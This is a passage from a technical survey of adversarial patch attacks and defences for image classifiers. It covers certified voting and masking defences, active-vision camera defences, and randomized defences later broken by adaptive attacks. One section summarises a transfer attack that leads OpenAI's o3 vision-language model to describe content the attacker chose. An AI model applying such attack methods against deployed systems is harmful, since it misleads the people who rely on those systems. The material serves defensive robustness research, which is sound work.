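A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so it gives 32 bands. With $s=4$ and $m=5$, a patch touches 8 bands, so the lead must exceed 16. If the correct class has 22 votes and its nearest rival has 5, the worst patch changes the count to 14 against 13, and the correct class still wins. If the count is 20 against 6, the worst patch changes it to 12 against 14, so the rule gives no guarantee, although a real patch may not be able to switch all eight votes.

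The proof holds for any network and any method of finding the patch. It also holds for a patch of any height, so the certificate covers an attacker who repaints five adjacent columns from top to bottom. But it depends on counting votes. If the model averaged unbounded scores instead, a single band that overlaps the patch could outweigh all the others.

Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against 5 × 5 patches, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. An earlier defence by Chiang and colleagues had certified 30.3%, with a clean accuracy of 47.8%. On ImageNet, band voting certified only 13.9% of images against patches of 42 × 42 pixels, and clean accuracy was 44.6%.

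The word "derandomized" marks a contrast with older methods, which have too many possible views to classify them all and so classify a random sample. Those methods usually estimate only the winner's share of the votes and assume that one rival gets the rest. In the example above, the winner would then need more than 75% of the votes, which is 50% plus the 25% that the patch can touch. It has only 22 of 32 votes, or 69%, so the image would lose its certificate. In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, classifying every band certified 57.4% of images, while classifying a random sample of bands certified 50.4%.

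### From narrow bands to small masks

A band 19 pixels wide contains about 8% of a 224-pixel-wide photograph, which is often too little to recognise the object. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) kept the voting rule but replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. Attention helps here because transformers cope better with mostly hidden images, although it had not made them inherently robust to attack. Transformers can also drop the tokens of hidden regions, which saves computation. With 19-pixel bands, a smoothed ResNet-50 certified 18.3% of ImageNet against a 32 × 32 patch (2% of the photograph), while a transformer of similar size certified 31.6%. Processing 1,024 images took the ResNet 149.5 seconds and the transformer 14 seconds.

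The patch touches 50 of the 224 bands in this setting, so the lead must exceed 100 votes. Wider bands increase the required lead but show the network more of the image. When Salman and colleagues widened the bands to 37 pixels at test time, the clean accuracy of their largest transformer rose from 69.3% to 73.2%, and its certified accuracy stayed at about 38%.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, turned the idea around and hid only a small part of the image at a time. For a 32-pixel patch, their formula gives a grid of 36 overlapping masks, each 64 pixels wide. One mask hides about 8% of the photograph, and wherever the patch lies, at least one of them hides it completely. PatchCleanser then works as follows:

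1. It classifies the image once under each mask. If all the predictions agree, it outputs that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose prediction differs from the majority, keeps that mask in place, and adds every mask in the set as a second one.
3. If all the predictions with two masks agree with the first mask's prediction, it outputs that label.
4. If no minority prediction passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

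The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under all 666 pairs of masks, including each mask paired with itself. If an image meets this condition, the output is still correct after an attacker adds a patch. The first-round predictions can't all agree on a wrong label, because the mask that hides the patch gives the correct one. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and gives the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, the first mask that hides the patch gives the correct label as a minority prediction, which passes the second round because every second mask gives the same label.

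The table compares results for a 2% patch on ImageNet and a patch of about 2.4%, or 5 × 5 pixels, on CIFAR-10.

| Method | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band voting, original | 44.4% | 14.0% | 83.8% | 57.6% |
| Band voting, ViT-B | 69.3% | 38.3% | 90.8% | 67.6% |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% | 97.8% | 78.8% |
| PatchCleanser, ViT-B | 83.9% | 62.1% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
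| CertMask, ViT-B (claimed) | 84.5% | 75.5% | 98.8% | 96.4% |

(Salman and colleagues label their CIFAR-10 patch 4 × 4, but their figures for older defences match those that Xiang and colleagues list for 2.4%, so the patch was probably 5 × 5.)

The guarantees improved as models were given more of the image. PatchCleanser's classifier receives almost the whole image, and the proof works because every possible patch location has a mask that hides it. The proof doesn't require a small field of view, which reduces accuracy.

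*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent figures, but its proof is incomplete. The method uses one round of masks, placed so that exactly six hide any given patch. If the predictions for the masked images disagree and one class has exactly six votes, CertMask outputs that class. Otherwise it outputs the majority class. The paper's theorems cover the placement and number of masks, but none proves that this vote returns the true label.

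By the paper's formula, the ImageNet setting needs 1,176 masks, and 1,170 of them leave part of the patch visible. An attacker who controlled those 1,170 predictions could leave one correct and make the other 1,169 agree on a wrong class. The true class would then have seven votes instead of six, and the wrong class would win. A real patch may not allow such precise control, but a certificate has to rule out this attack. The paper reports 64.9% certified accuracy and 82.4% clean accuracy for MSGreedyCutout, the strongest earlier transformer-based defence in its comparison.

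Other recent papers extend older methods. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) adapts PatchCleanser to images with several labels and still calls PatchCleanser the state of the art for single-label classification. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) extends vote counting to a model's top $k$ predictions.

### What a certificate leaves open

Certified accuracy can be far below accuracy under attack, because the proof has to allow for patches that may not exist. Certified accuracy also depends on how well the classifier handles masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to two normally trained traffic-sign classifiers. For a patch covering 2.4% of the image, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the images. Training the classifiers on masked images raised these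 figures to 53.5% and 60.0% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

With PatchCleanser, the first of the normally trained classifiers still had 72.8% accuracy against actual patches. The attacker had designed those patches against the undefended model, so 72.8% is a loose upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which could be as low as 1.7%.

A weaker kind of certificate guarantees only that the model will either answer correctly or raise an alarm. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, Minority Reports, a masking defence of this kind, certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. An attacker can make such a system raise the alarm every time, which may be acceptable if a person can take over but not in a driverless car. For masking-based detectors, *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) found that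 the gap between certified and measured success was much smaller on ImageNet than on traffic signs.

PatchCleanser's certificate also requires the clean image and its true label, so it describes performance on a test set and can't guarantee the prediction for an image received in deployment. *MRCert* (2026) offers certified recovery for images that already contain a patch, and claims to be the first masking defence to do so. The band rule can already give a more limited guarantee. Because the received image and the clean one differ only in the patch, a large enough lead on the received image proves that the clean one would have got the same label, though that label may be wrong.

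All these guarantees assume a limit on the size or number of patches. If a patch is wider than PatchCleanser estimates, its masks may not cover the patch completely. Two patches are also harder to defend against than one. PatchCleanser certified 63.2% of 500 ImageNet images against one patch covering 2% of the image, and 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each.

### Changes to a few pixels, and changes to all of them

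Bands and masks both exploit the fact that a patch is compact. An attacker who changes a few pixels scattered over the image could touch every band. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, had addressed this case a few months earlier with views made of scattered pixels. Their method keeps $k$ randomly chosen pixels and replaces the rest with the "no data" value, then takes a majority vote over many such views. If the attacker changes $\rho$ of the image's $N$ pixels, the probability that a view contains at least one of them is

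$$\Delta=1-\binom{N-\rho}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}.$$

The attacker can alter at most a share $\Delta$ of the votes, so the correct class keeps its majority if it has more than $\tfrac12+\Delta$ of them. On MNIST, views of 45 of the 784 pixels gave the largest median certificate, with half of the test images certified against changes to at least eight pixels. For eight changed pixels, $\Delta$ is about 0.38, so the correct class needs about 88% of the votes. On ImageNet, the median certificate was 16 pixels. There are about $4\times10^{73}$ ways to choose 45 pixels from an MNIST image, so the method estimates the vote shares from samples.

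Randomized ablation also covers patches in principle, since a 5 × 5 patch changes 25 pixels. But 45 randomly chosen pixels include at least one of those 25 about 78% of the time, which makes a certificate impossible. A band two columns wide contains more pixels (56) but overlaps the patch only 21% of the time.

None of these methods gives a guarantee against a small L∞ perturbation, because they all depend on the attacker having to leave some views unchanged. If every pixel can change by two levels, the attacker can alter all 32 bands of a CIFAR-10 image, and the rule would then require a lead of more than 64 votes when only 32 are cast.

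Levine and Feizi also attacked band voting with L∞ perturbations on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using smooth scores in place of the votes. Band voting did somewhat worse than an undefended network, so a model can have a guarantee against patches without being more robust to small changes across the whole image.

### When the image determines the gaze

The proofs above rely on views that the attacker can't choose, and a learned gaze policy breaks this condition. They therefore don't cover active-vision models with such a policy, although these models seem natural candidates for the certificates because they already work from partial views. The following argument is inferred from the proofs and doesn't appear in any of the certification papers discussed here.

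Suppose a model takes $T$ glimpses and counts one vote for each. If the glimpse positions are fixed, geometry limits how many glimpses a patch can touch. A learned gaze policy instead computes the positions from the image, including the patch. The policy of Mnih and colleagues, for example, explored the region around the object, and an attacker can try to make the patch look like such a region. If the patch attracts every glimpse, it can change all $T$ votes, and a certificate would need a lead of more than $2T$, which is impossible with only $T$ votes. A proof has to cover this worst case unless something rules it out.

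The patch can change the result without appearing in most of the glimpses. Once it has altered one glimpse, it can send later ones to uninformative parts of the image, where they produce wrong votes from unaltered pixels. A recurrent state causes the same problem even when the glimpse positions are fixed, because one altered glimpse affects every later prediction. The count is valid only if the model classifies each glimpse separately.

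Some models still have a limited guarantee. If a model starts at a fixed point, receives only small crops, and makes no random choices, a patch has no effect when it lies outside every crop the model takes from the clean image. The first crop is unchanged, so the model chooses the same second fixation point, and so on to the end. However, an attacker who can place the patch anywhere will put it where the model does look. Saccader, GFNet and the model of Choi and colleagues lack even this guarantee, because they use a wider area of the image to choose their fixation points.

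The bound still holds for random fixation points if the model draws them independently of the image. For example, if a model classifies 96-pixel crops from uniformly random positions in a 224-pixel photograph, with wrap-around at the edges, a 32-pixel patch overlaps about 32% of the crops. The correct class then needs a lead of more than 64 percentage points.

Giving up the learned gaze policy can reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, *EVA* (2026) tested a hard-attention model with its gaze restricted to the centre or a corner, or chosen at random, and performance fell in each case. The recurrent attention model and its successor DRAM also lost a lot of accuracy with random or corner fixations. Choi and colleagues had found no significant difference between learned and random fixation points on ImageNet, so the loss in accuracy depends on the model and the data.

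PatchCleanser shows that a defense can be provably robust even when its choices depend on the image. The image determines which masks go on to the second round, but they come from a fixed set, and the certificate checks every pair. Checking every possibility would be harder with glimpses, since four successive choices among 36 positions give about 1.7 million sequences. Even checking them all on the clean image wouldn't be enough, because a glimpse can contain the patch, whereas a suitable mask removes it.

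### Certifying a choice made from a noisy image

No published work appears to certify a learned gaze policy. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, certifying a learned mask that depends on the image. The paper points out that some earlier smoothing methods adjusted the noise to each input without a sound proof, because the analysis did not cover the whole procedure. A certificate for a gaze policy would have the same flaw if it treated the chosen fixation points as fixed.

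Their solution adds noise before the model makes its choice. In the first step, the model adds Gaussian noise to the image and computes a mask from the noisy version, with a weight between 0 and 1 for every pixel. In the second step, it multiplies the original image by the mask and adds fresh noise. A classifier combines both noisy versions, and the final output is the most common label over many runs. The attacker can influence the mask only through the noise, so the proof can bound that influence. With noise levels $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ for the two steps, no L∞ perturbation smaller than

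$$r=\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_+)-\Phi^{-1}(p_-)}{2\sqrt{d\,(1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2)}}$$

can change the output. Here $p_+$ is a lower bound on the winner's share of the runs, $p_-$ is an upper bound on any other class's share, $d$ is the number of input values, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

Masking helps because the second step needs less noise when the mask removes more of the image. If the mask keeps a quarter of the values and sets the rest to zero, the standard deviation of that noise can be halved without weakening the guarantee. But on ImageNet, masking raised certified accuracy by only 1.6 points at most over ordinary randomized smoothing. The certified perturbations are also small. If the two noise levels combine to the equivalent of $\sigma=0.5$ and the winning class gets 99.9% of the runs, $r$ is about one level out of 255 for a 224×224 colour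 image.

The same theory covers more than two steps under the L2 norm, and each step can depend on the noisy results of earlier ones. A recurrent glimpse model seems to qualify if it adds noise to every crop and chooses each fixation point only from earlier noisy crops. The certified radius would be divided by the square root of the number of glimpses, so four glimpses would halve it. Nobody seems to have tested this inference either. The guarantee would also do little against patches, because a 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image can have an L2 norm of up to 8.7, while the noise level in the example above gives a radius of about 1.5.

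## Cameras that move and models that zoom

In all the experiments so far, the model took its glimpses from a single image that the attacker had finished altering before the first glimpse. A camera that moves around an object collects pixels that no earlier image contained. The attacker can still put an adversarial patch on the object, but the camera's position determines how the patch appears.

### Why a new viewpoint can defeat a patch

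Let $A(o_s,p)$ be the image the camera takes from viewpoint $s$ when patch $p$ is in the scene. An attacker who plans for one viewpoint chooses the patch that maximises the loss on that image. When the camera turns, the patch becomes narrower and moves to another part of the image. The classifier then no longer receives the pattern that fooled it, much as shifted crops disrupted the perturbations in the 2015 experiments.

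An attacker who expects the camera to move can use EOT, with the viewpoint as the random transformation:

$$\max_p\;\mathbb E_{s}\,L\big(f(A(o_s,p)),\,y\big).$$

The farther the camera can move, the harder it is for one patch to fool the model from every viewpoint. A flat patch seen at an angle $\theta$ from the front appears $\cos\theta$ times as wide. At 20° it keeps 94% of its width, at 60° half, and at 90° it disappears. Over a narrow range of angles, the patch looks almost the same, so one pattern can work from every viewpoint. The vote-counting certificates of the previous section also don't help if the patch is visible from every viewpoint.

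### A belief and a policy

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, gave a recurrent model control of the camera. Their system, EAD, repeats four steps:

1. The camera takes an image $o_t$ from its current horizontal and vertical angles.
2. A perception model combines the image with its belief $b_{t-1}$, a summary of the earlier images. It outputs a new belief $b_t$ and a prediction.
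3. A policy model turns the belief into a rotation $a_t$.
4. The camera rotates by that amount, and the loop starts again.

The policy affects the loss only through the next image, so training it by backpropagation requires a gradient through the camera's movement. Wu and colleagues got this gradient from EG3D, a differentiable generative model that renders a face or a car from any angle. They first trained the perception model on random viewpoints, because training it and the policy from scratch was unstable. Then they trained the two together, so that the loss after each movement adjusted both the prediction and the choice of viewpoint.

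They also give a theoretical account of what the policy learns. With unlimited data and model capacity, and a suitable loss, the best policy chooses the movement that most reduces the uncertainty about the label $y$:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\big[H(y\mid b_{t-1})-H(y\mid b_{t-1},o_t)\big].$$

$H$ is the conditional entropy, which is zero when the label is certain. However, a patch can make a model predict the wrong label with high confidence. Training with true labels discourages this, but only for the kinds of patches that occur in training.

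During training, EAD received patches of random noise, which probably taught it to cope with a region that contains nothing useful. Wu and colleagues argue that with enough samples the noise would include every adversarial patch, but this is true only in the limit of infinitely many samples. A patch that covers 8% of their 112 × 112 pixel images has about 3,000 colour values, so a random draw will practically never resemble an optimised pattern.

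### Face recognition

In the main experiment, EAD took four looks at a face wearing adversarial glasses and decided whether it matched another face. The attacker tries either to make the system accept the wearer as a particular other person (impersonation) or to stop it from recognising the wearer (dodging). Wu and colleagues measured clean accuracy on 2,000 pairs of faces and attack success on 100 pairs. The attacks used patches covering 8% of the image and 150 optimisation steps.

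The table includes three defences that work on a single view. Segment and Complete (SAC) and PatchZero locate and remove the patch, while Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA) uses adversarial training with patches. All three were trained on adversarial patches, unlike EAD. The 3DAdv attack optimises a patch to work from viewpoints up to 15° off centre, and the adaptive attack also accounts for the defence.

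| Model | Clean accuracy | 3DAdv, impersonation | Adaptive, impersonation | 3DAdv, dodging | Adaptive, dodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.9% | 89.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| SAC | 80.6% | 22.1% | 51.7% | 85.8% | 85.0% |
| PatchZero | 85.9% | 27.4% | 61.0% | 20.4% | 69.4% |
| DOA | 79.6% | 89.9% | 89.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| EAD | 90.5% | 7.2% | 8.3% | 13.7% | 22.1% |

EAD has the lowest attack success rate in every column and slightly better clean accuracy than the undefended model. Wu and colleagues also tested EAD's parts separately, which helps show where the gain comes from. The next table gives success rates for impersonation. MIM is a momentum attack that does not account for changes of viewpoint.

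| Version | MIM | 3DAdv | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, several random viewpoints | 4.2% | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Perception model, random viewpoints | 18.1% | 30.8% | 31.1% |
| Perception model and learned policy | 3.1% | 11.3% | 15.6% |
| The same, trained with noise patches | 4.1% | 7.2% | 8.3% |

Moving the camera at random is enough to defeat a patch made for one view. It lowers MIM's success rate from 100% to 4.2%, and EAD's full system does no better. But 3DAdv still succeeds in 76.8% of cases under the same random movement. EAD's camera can turn only about 20° to either side, so the adversarial glasses look similar from every position it can reach, and an attack designed for several viewpoints remains effective.

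EAD's remaining protection against 3DAdv must come from how it chooses and combines views. Adding the learned policy lowers the attack's success rate from 30.8% to 11.3%, whereas learned fixation points gave Choi and colleagues no clear benefit on still images. Part of this gain may come from the joint training, which also continues to train the perception model. In another test, when the trained EAD model kept the same weights but moved at random, extra views no longer reduced the patch's effect. This is evidence that the policy matters, although a model trained on viewpoints it chose may also handle random ones poorly.

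### Attacking the policy

A patch can affect EAD both through its appearance in the images and by changing how the camera moves. Backpropagating through all four steps needs nearly 90 GB of graphics memory, so the main adaptive attack by Wu and colleagues replaces the learned policy with uniformly random movements. Because these movements don't depend on the patch, EOT doesn't need the extra REINFORCE term. But the attack optimises the patch for average performance over random viewpoints, while the real policy may move the camera to the viewpoints where the patch works worst.

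Wu and colleagues tried three other adaptive attacks. One distorts the belief, and another is designed to make the policy keep the camera still so that the model never gets a better view. The third computes the full gradient through four steps, saving memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them.

The full-gradient attack succeeded in 7.3% of impersonation cases and 15.8% of dodging cases, compared with 8.3% and 22.1% for the attack with random movements. The full-gradient attack uses strictly more information, so it should have done at least as well. Wu and colleagues suspect vanishing or exploding gradients, which is plausible but would mean that gradient masking weakened the attack.

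As printed, the objective for the attack on the policy adds the size of the camera's movement to the quantity the attacker maximises, which would reward large movements instead of no movement. This may just be a misprint.

An attacker could avoid computing gradients through the camera by running the real model, recording the viewpoints it visits, optimising the patch for those viewpoints, and repeating these steps as the path changes. This would concentrate the attack on the views the policy selects most often.

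### Learning to move by trial and error

EAD's policy looks only one step ahead and sometimes returns to viewpoints it has already visited. Its training also needs a differentiable simulator. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a successor, Rein-EAD. It trains the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO needs only the results of movements, not gradients through them, which reduced memory use enough to extend the run from four steps to 16.

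The reward for each step is the previous loss minus the discounted new loss:

$$r_t=L(\hat y_{t-1},y)-\gamma L(\hat y_t,y).$$

Summing the rewards over $H$ steps with discount factor $\gamma$ cancels the intermediate losses and leaves $L(\hat y_0,y)-\gamma^{H}L(\hat y_H,y)$. The policy can therefore accept a less informative view now if it leads to a better final prediction. Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding only a reduction in uncertainty. 3DAdv impersonation attacks succeeded 11.4% of the time against that version, compared with 7.4% against the version trained with the loss-based reward, and they point out that rewarding only lower uncertainty can encourage confident mistakes.

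Rein-EAD also replaced the noise patches with adversarial ones. Yang and colleagues generated these before training by running PGD against the network that extracts features from each image. They distinguish this from adversarial training because the patches stay fixed as the model learns, but the model still trains on adversarial examples. In the test against 3DAdv, the patches mattered more than the longer run. With 16 steps but no PGD patches, 3DAdv succeeded in 12.8% of impersonation cases. Adding the patches lowered this to 7.4%, about the same as for the original EAD.

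Rein-EAD's clean accuracy on faces was 89.0%, slightly below EAD's. The table compares the attack success rates of the two systems:

| Attack | EAD, impersonation | Rein-EAD, impersonation | EAD, dodging | Rein-EAD, dodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DAdv, not adapted to the defence | 7.2% | 7.4% | 13.7% | 13.5% |
| Adaptive, random movements | 8.3% | 4.2% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive, belief only | 1.0% | 2.1% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
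| Adaptive, policy only | 9.4% | 2.2% | 16.8% | 2.1% |
| Adaptive, full gradient over four steps | 7.3% | – | 15.8% | – |

All the adaptive attacks on Rein-EAD succeeded less often than 3DAdv, which ignores the defence. With about 100 pairs per test, some of the gaps amount to only a few faces, but an attack designed for the defence should succeed at least as often as one that isn't. The lower adaptive success rates are therefore weak evidence that Rein-EAD is more robust than EAD. The full-gradient attack would have been a useful check, but Yang and colleagues couldn't extend it to 16 steps.

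The model showed a clearer weakness on OmniObject3D, a collection of scanned objects, which were rendered from viewpoints the model chose. The test set had 1,192 objects in 176 classes, and the patch covered 20% of the object's bounding box in the front view. Clean accuracy was 88.9%. MeshAdv, an attack that optimises the patch over the camera's whole range, succeeded in only 4.3% of cases, while the adaptive attack with random movements succeeded in 29.0%.

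Both attacks plan for many viewpoints, so the change of viewpoint doesn't explain the difference. MeshAdv appears to target only the ordinary classifier, while the adaptive attack also targets the recurrent part that combines the views. Much of the protection against MeshAdv therefore came from the attacker's ignorance of that part. Adaptive attacks still succeeded less often against Rein-EAD than against the single-view defences, where they succeeded in 45% to 100% of cases.

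The camera could also move more freely here than with faces. Yang and colleagues limit its angles so that the model can't "cheat" by turning until the patch is hidden. On OmniObject3D, however, it can move 90° to either side or directly above the object, where a patch on the front may be barely visible. Moving there is a legitimate defence if a robot can walk around the object, but it won't help if the attacker covers several sides. Moving the camera also can't reveal what a patch covers. In one failure, a patch covered the face of a green doll and the model kept classifying the doll as broccoli.

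### Finding vehicles in simulated streets

Wu and colleagues tested EAD on object detection in 360 scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator, with patches on billboards. Without an attack, both EAD and the undefended detector had a mean average precision of 46.6. Three attacks, each with 150 steps, lowered it to between 30.6 and 34.2 for the undefended detector and to about 39 for EAD. With local gradient smoothing, which smooths suspicious regions in a single image, it was between 36.4 and 37.8. The moving camera therefore improved on simple image processing by only about two to three points.

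On cars rendered by EG3D, EAD scored higher under attack than the undefended detector, partly because it was already better at detecting cars without an attack. Their clean scores were 75.9 and 63.4. A momentum attack with a rectangular patch lowered these to 58.8 and 48.8, so EAD lost more points.

Rein-EAD's results in CARLA look much stronger. Patches on the sides of vehicles lowered the undefended detector's average precision from 81.0 to between 28.5 and 38.9, while Rein-EAD stayed between 82.0 and 82.9, close to its clean score of 83.2. But it was trained on all 41 vehicle models used in the test, though in other locations. Yang and colleagues also report no attack through the policy for this task. On OmniObject3D, such an attack raised the success rate nearly sevenfold, even with random movements in place of the real ones.

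All these results come from simulators, and neither team reports a trial with a printed patch and a real camera. The face experiments depend especially heavily on simulation. The generator EG3D reconstructed each head from a single photograph and filled in whatever the photograph didn't show with plausible detail, so its side views lack the new evidence about identity that a side view of a real person would provide. Training and testing also used the same generator, and the simulated camera always turned by exactly the requested angle.

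### Zooming into a fixed image

Some vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can crop or enlarge parts of an image while they reason. If the model first received a downsized copy, zooming in reveals new details. But every crop comes from the same attacked file, so zooming, unlike moving a camera, adds nothing that the attacker couldn't already alter.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested a transfer attack on OpenAI's o3, a model with visual reasoning. The attack is designed to make the model describe content chosen by the attacker. The paper concludes that visual reasoning "adds little robustness". In some cases, o3 detected suspicious artefacts in the image but still gave the answer the attacker wanted. The test covered visual reasoning as a whole, so it doesn't measure the effect of zooming alone.

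Attackers already optimise perturbations over many crops, for reasons unrelated to zooming. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes much of the success of two earlier transfer attacks, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, to random cropping and to matching the features of a target image. The attack on o3 uses several crops for each update and was weaker with only one. Such a perturbation resembles a patch optimised over many viewpoints, so it may also survive the crops a model chooses for itself. Running the same model on the same attacked images with its zoom function on and off would test this.

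## Claimed defences that fell to better attacks

Several published defences use parts of a glimpse model without its gaze policy. Two crop or resize the image at random, and a third processes the whole image at several resolutions. Their designers reported large gains in robustness, but later evaluators used attacks that accounted for the transformations and found little or no gain.

### Random crops

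*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five ways of altering an image before classifying it. One resembles a series of random glimpses. The defender cuts 30 windows of 90 × 90 pixels, each covering 16% of the image, from a 224 × 224 photograph, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's 30 predictions.

In the first test on ImageNet, the attacker knew the weights of the ResNet-50 classifier but not that the defender would crop the image. The averaged predictions were correct for 40% to 60% of the attacked images, compared with 76% for the undefended network on clean ones. Guo and colleagues then retrained the network on transformed images and gave the attacker the new weights, but still did not reveal the cropping. The cropping defence was 41.1% to 49.5% accurate under four attacks, down from 65.4% on clean images. The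 L2 norm of these perturbations was 6% of the image's norm, or roughly 8 levels per colour value in a photograph of medium brightness.

As in the 2015 crop experiments, the attacks failed because the defence moved each perturbation and magnified it 2.5 times. Guo and colleagues concluded that randomness is "particularly crucial in developing strong defenses". They argued that an attacker would need one perturbation that works for the entire distribution of transformed images, which is harder than fooling a network on a single image. However, they did not test any attack that searched for such a perturbation.

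*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes an attack that defeated the cropping defence. Cropping and rescaling are differentiable, so the attacker needed only expectation over transformation (EOT) with fresh random crops. The paper gives no separate accuracy for cropping, but accuracy with the strongest of the five transformations fell from over 60% to 0%, and every targeted attack succeeded.

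The perturbations in this attack had a norm of only 1% of the image's, the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. (The paper's text puts the root-mean-square change at 0.05 and its table at 0.005. The smaller figure, about 1.3 levels out of 255, fits a norm of 1% better.)

### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, changed the image much less. Their defence resizes a 299 × 299 photograph to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame, and fills the rest with zeros. This gives 12,528 possible patterns and reduces accuracy on clean images very little.

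Xie and colleagues tested three attackers: one who ignored the random step, one who planned for a single pattern, and one who planned for 21 patterns at once. The table gives the defended accuracy of Inception-v3, a standard convolutional network, on photographs it classified correctly without the defence. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest L2 perturbation that causes an error, unlike the single-step FGSM.

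| Attacker plans for | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | FGSM, 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random step | 98.3% | 96.9% | 52.4% |
| 1 pattern | 98.2% | 97.4% | 51.8% |
| 21 patterns | 81.3% | 62.9% | 32.8% |

The defence scored 34 points lower under the Carlini–Wagner attack when the attacker planned for 21 patterns instead of one, so planning for more would probably have lowered its score further. Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns but called it "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge.

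EOT makes the attack possible because the attacker can use a fresh random sample of patterns at each step instead of running all of them, and many of the patterns differ by only a pixel or two. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, this attack lowered the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 32.8% to 0.0%. It used a smaller L∞ budget (8 levels instead of 10) and counted as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten runs. The paper attributes the earlier result to perturbations that had overfitted to the 21 fixed patterns.

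In another experiment, Xie and colleagues made the frame one pixel larger than the image, which leaves four possible positions. They computed perturbations for three of these positions and tested them in the fourth, where accuracy was still 70.2% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. They took this as evidence that even tiny shifts protect a network. But as with the 2015 crops, the attack had searched for the smallest successful perturbation, and a larger one might still have worked after the shift.

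The defence, combined with an adversarially trained network, also came second in the defence track of a 2017 competition, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) confirms. The combination scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for the adversarially trained network alone. That score is an average over 156 attacks, so it is a poor guide to how the defence would do against one attacker who had studied it. The 0.0% applies to the plain Inception-v3, not to this combination.

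Both defences appeared at the same conference in 2018. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from that conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The paper also argues that a model isn't more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

### A stack of resolutions

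Eye movements inspired *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). The eye jitters constantly, and even its smallest jumps shift the retinal image by about the finest detail the eye can resolve. Larger movements bring an object into sharper or blurrier parts of the visual field. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspected that people are hard to fool partly because they classify a stream of these varied views.

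To imitate the stream, the model makes four copies of each 32 × 32 CIFAR image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, then scales them all back up to full size. It shifts each copy at random by up to three pixels, adds noise before and after the rescaling, and slightly changes the contrast and colour. A ResNet-152 then classifies all four copies in one pass.

The second part of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small linear classifier on each layer's features and found that when an attack targeted the final output, most of the earlier layers' classifiers still predicted the true class. They therefore combined the layers' predictions, avoiding a plain average because a single fooled layer could dominate it.

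They designed a rule called CrossMax to prevent this. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so each layer's top-scoring class gets zero. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest of the new scores across layers from that class's score in every layer. Finally, it takes the $k$-th highest score for each class across the layers and predicts the class with the highest result.

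Suppose three layers give "cat" the scores 5, 4 and 0, and "dog" the scores 3, 1 and 12, because an attack has fooled the third layer. The averages are 3 for cat and 5.3 for dog, so a plain average outputs "dog". The first subtraction removes each layer's highest score, which leaves 0, 0 and −12 for cat and −2, −3 and 0 for dog. The second changes nothing, because the highest score for each class is already zero. With $k=2$, the model uses each class's second-highest score, which is 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so it outputs "cat".

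The reported robustness was remarkable for a model without adversarial training. The attack was the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, with $\varepsilon=8/255$ under L∞:

| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four resolutions only | 89.2% | 41.4% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
| With votes from the layers | 87.1% | 53.1% | 65.7% | 46.3% |
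| Three such models combined | 90.2% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 48.2% |
| Three models, adversarially trained | 87.0% | 78.1% | 61.2% | 51.3% |
| Best model on RobustBench at the time | – | 73.7% | – | 42.7% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from 128 images, so the 71.9% has a standard error of about 4 points. The attacked accuracies seem to come from running the model again on the finished adversarial images. AutoAttack's own figure for the three combined CIFAR-100 models was lower, at 37.3%, presumably because it drops an image after the model's first error on it.

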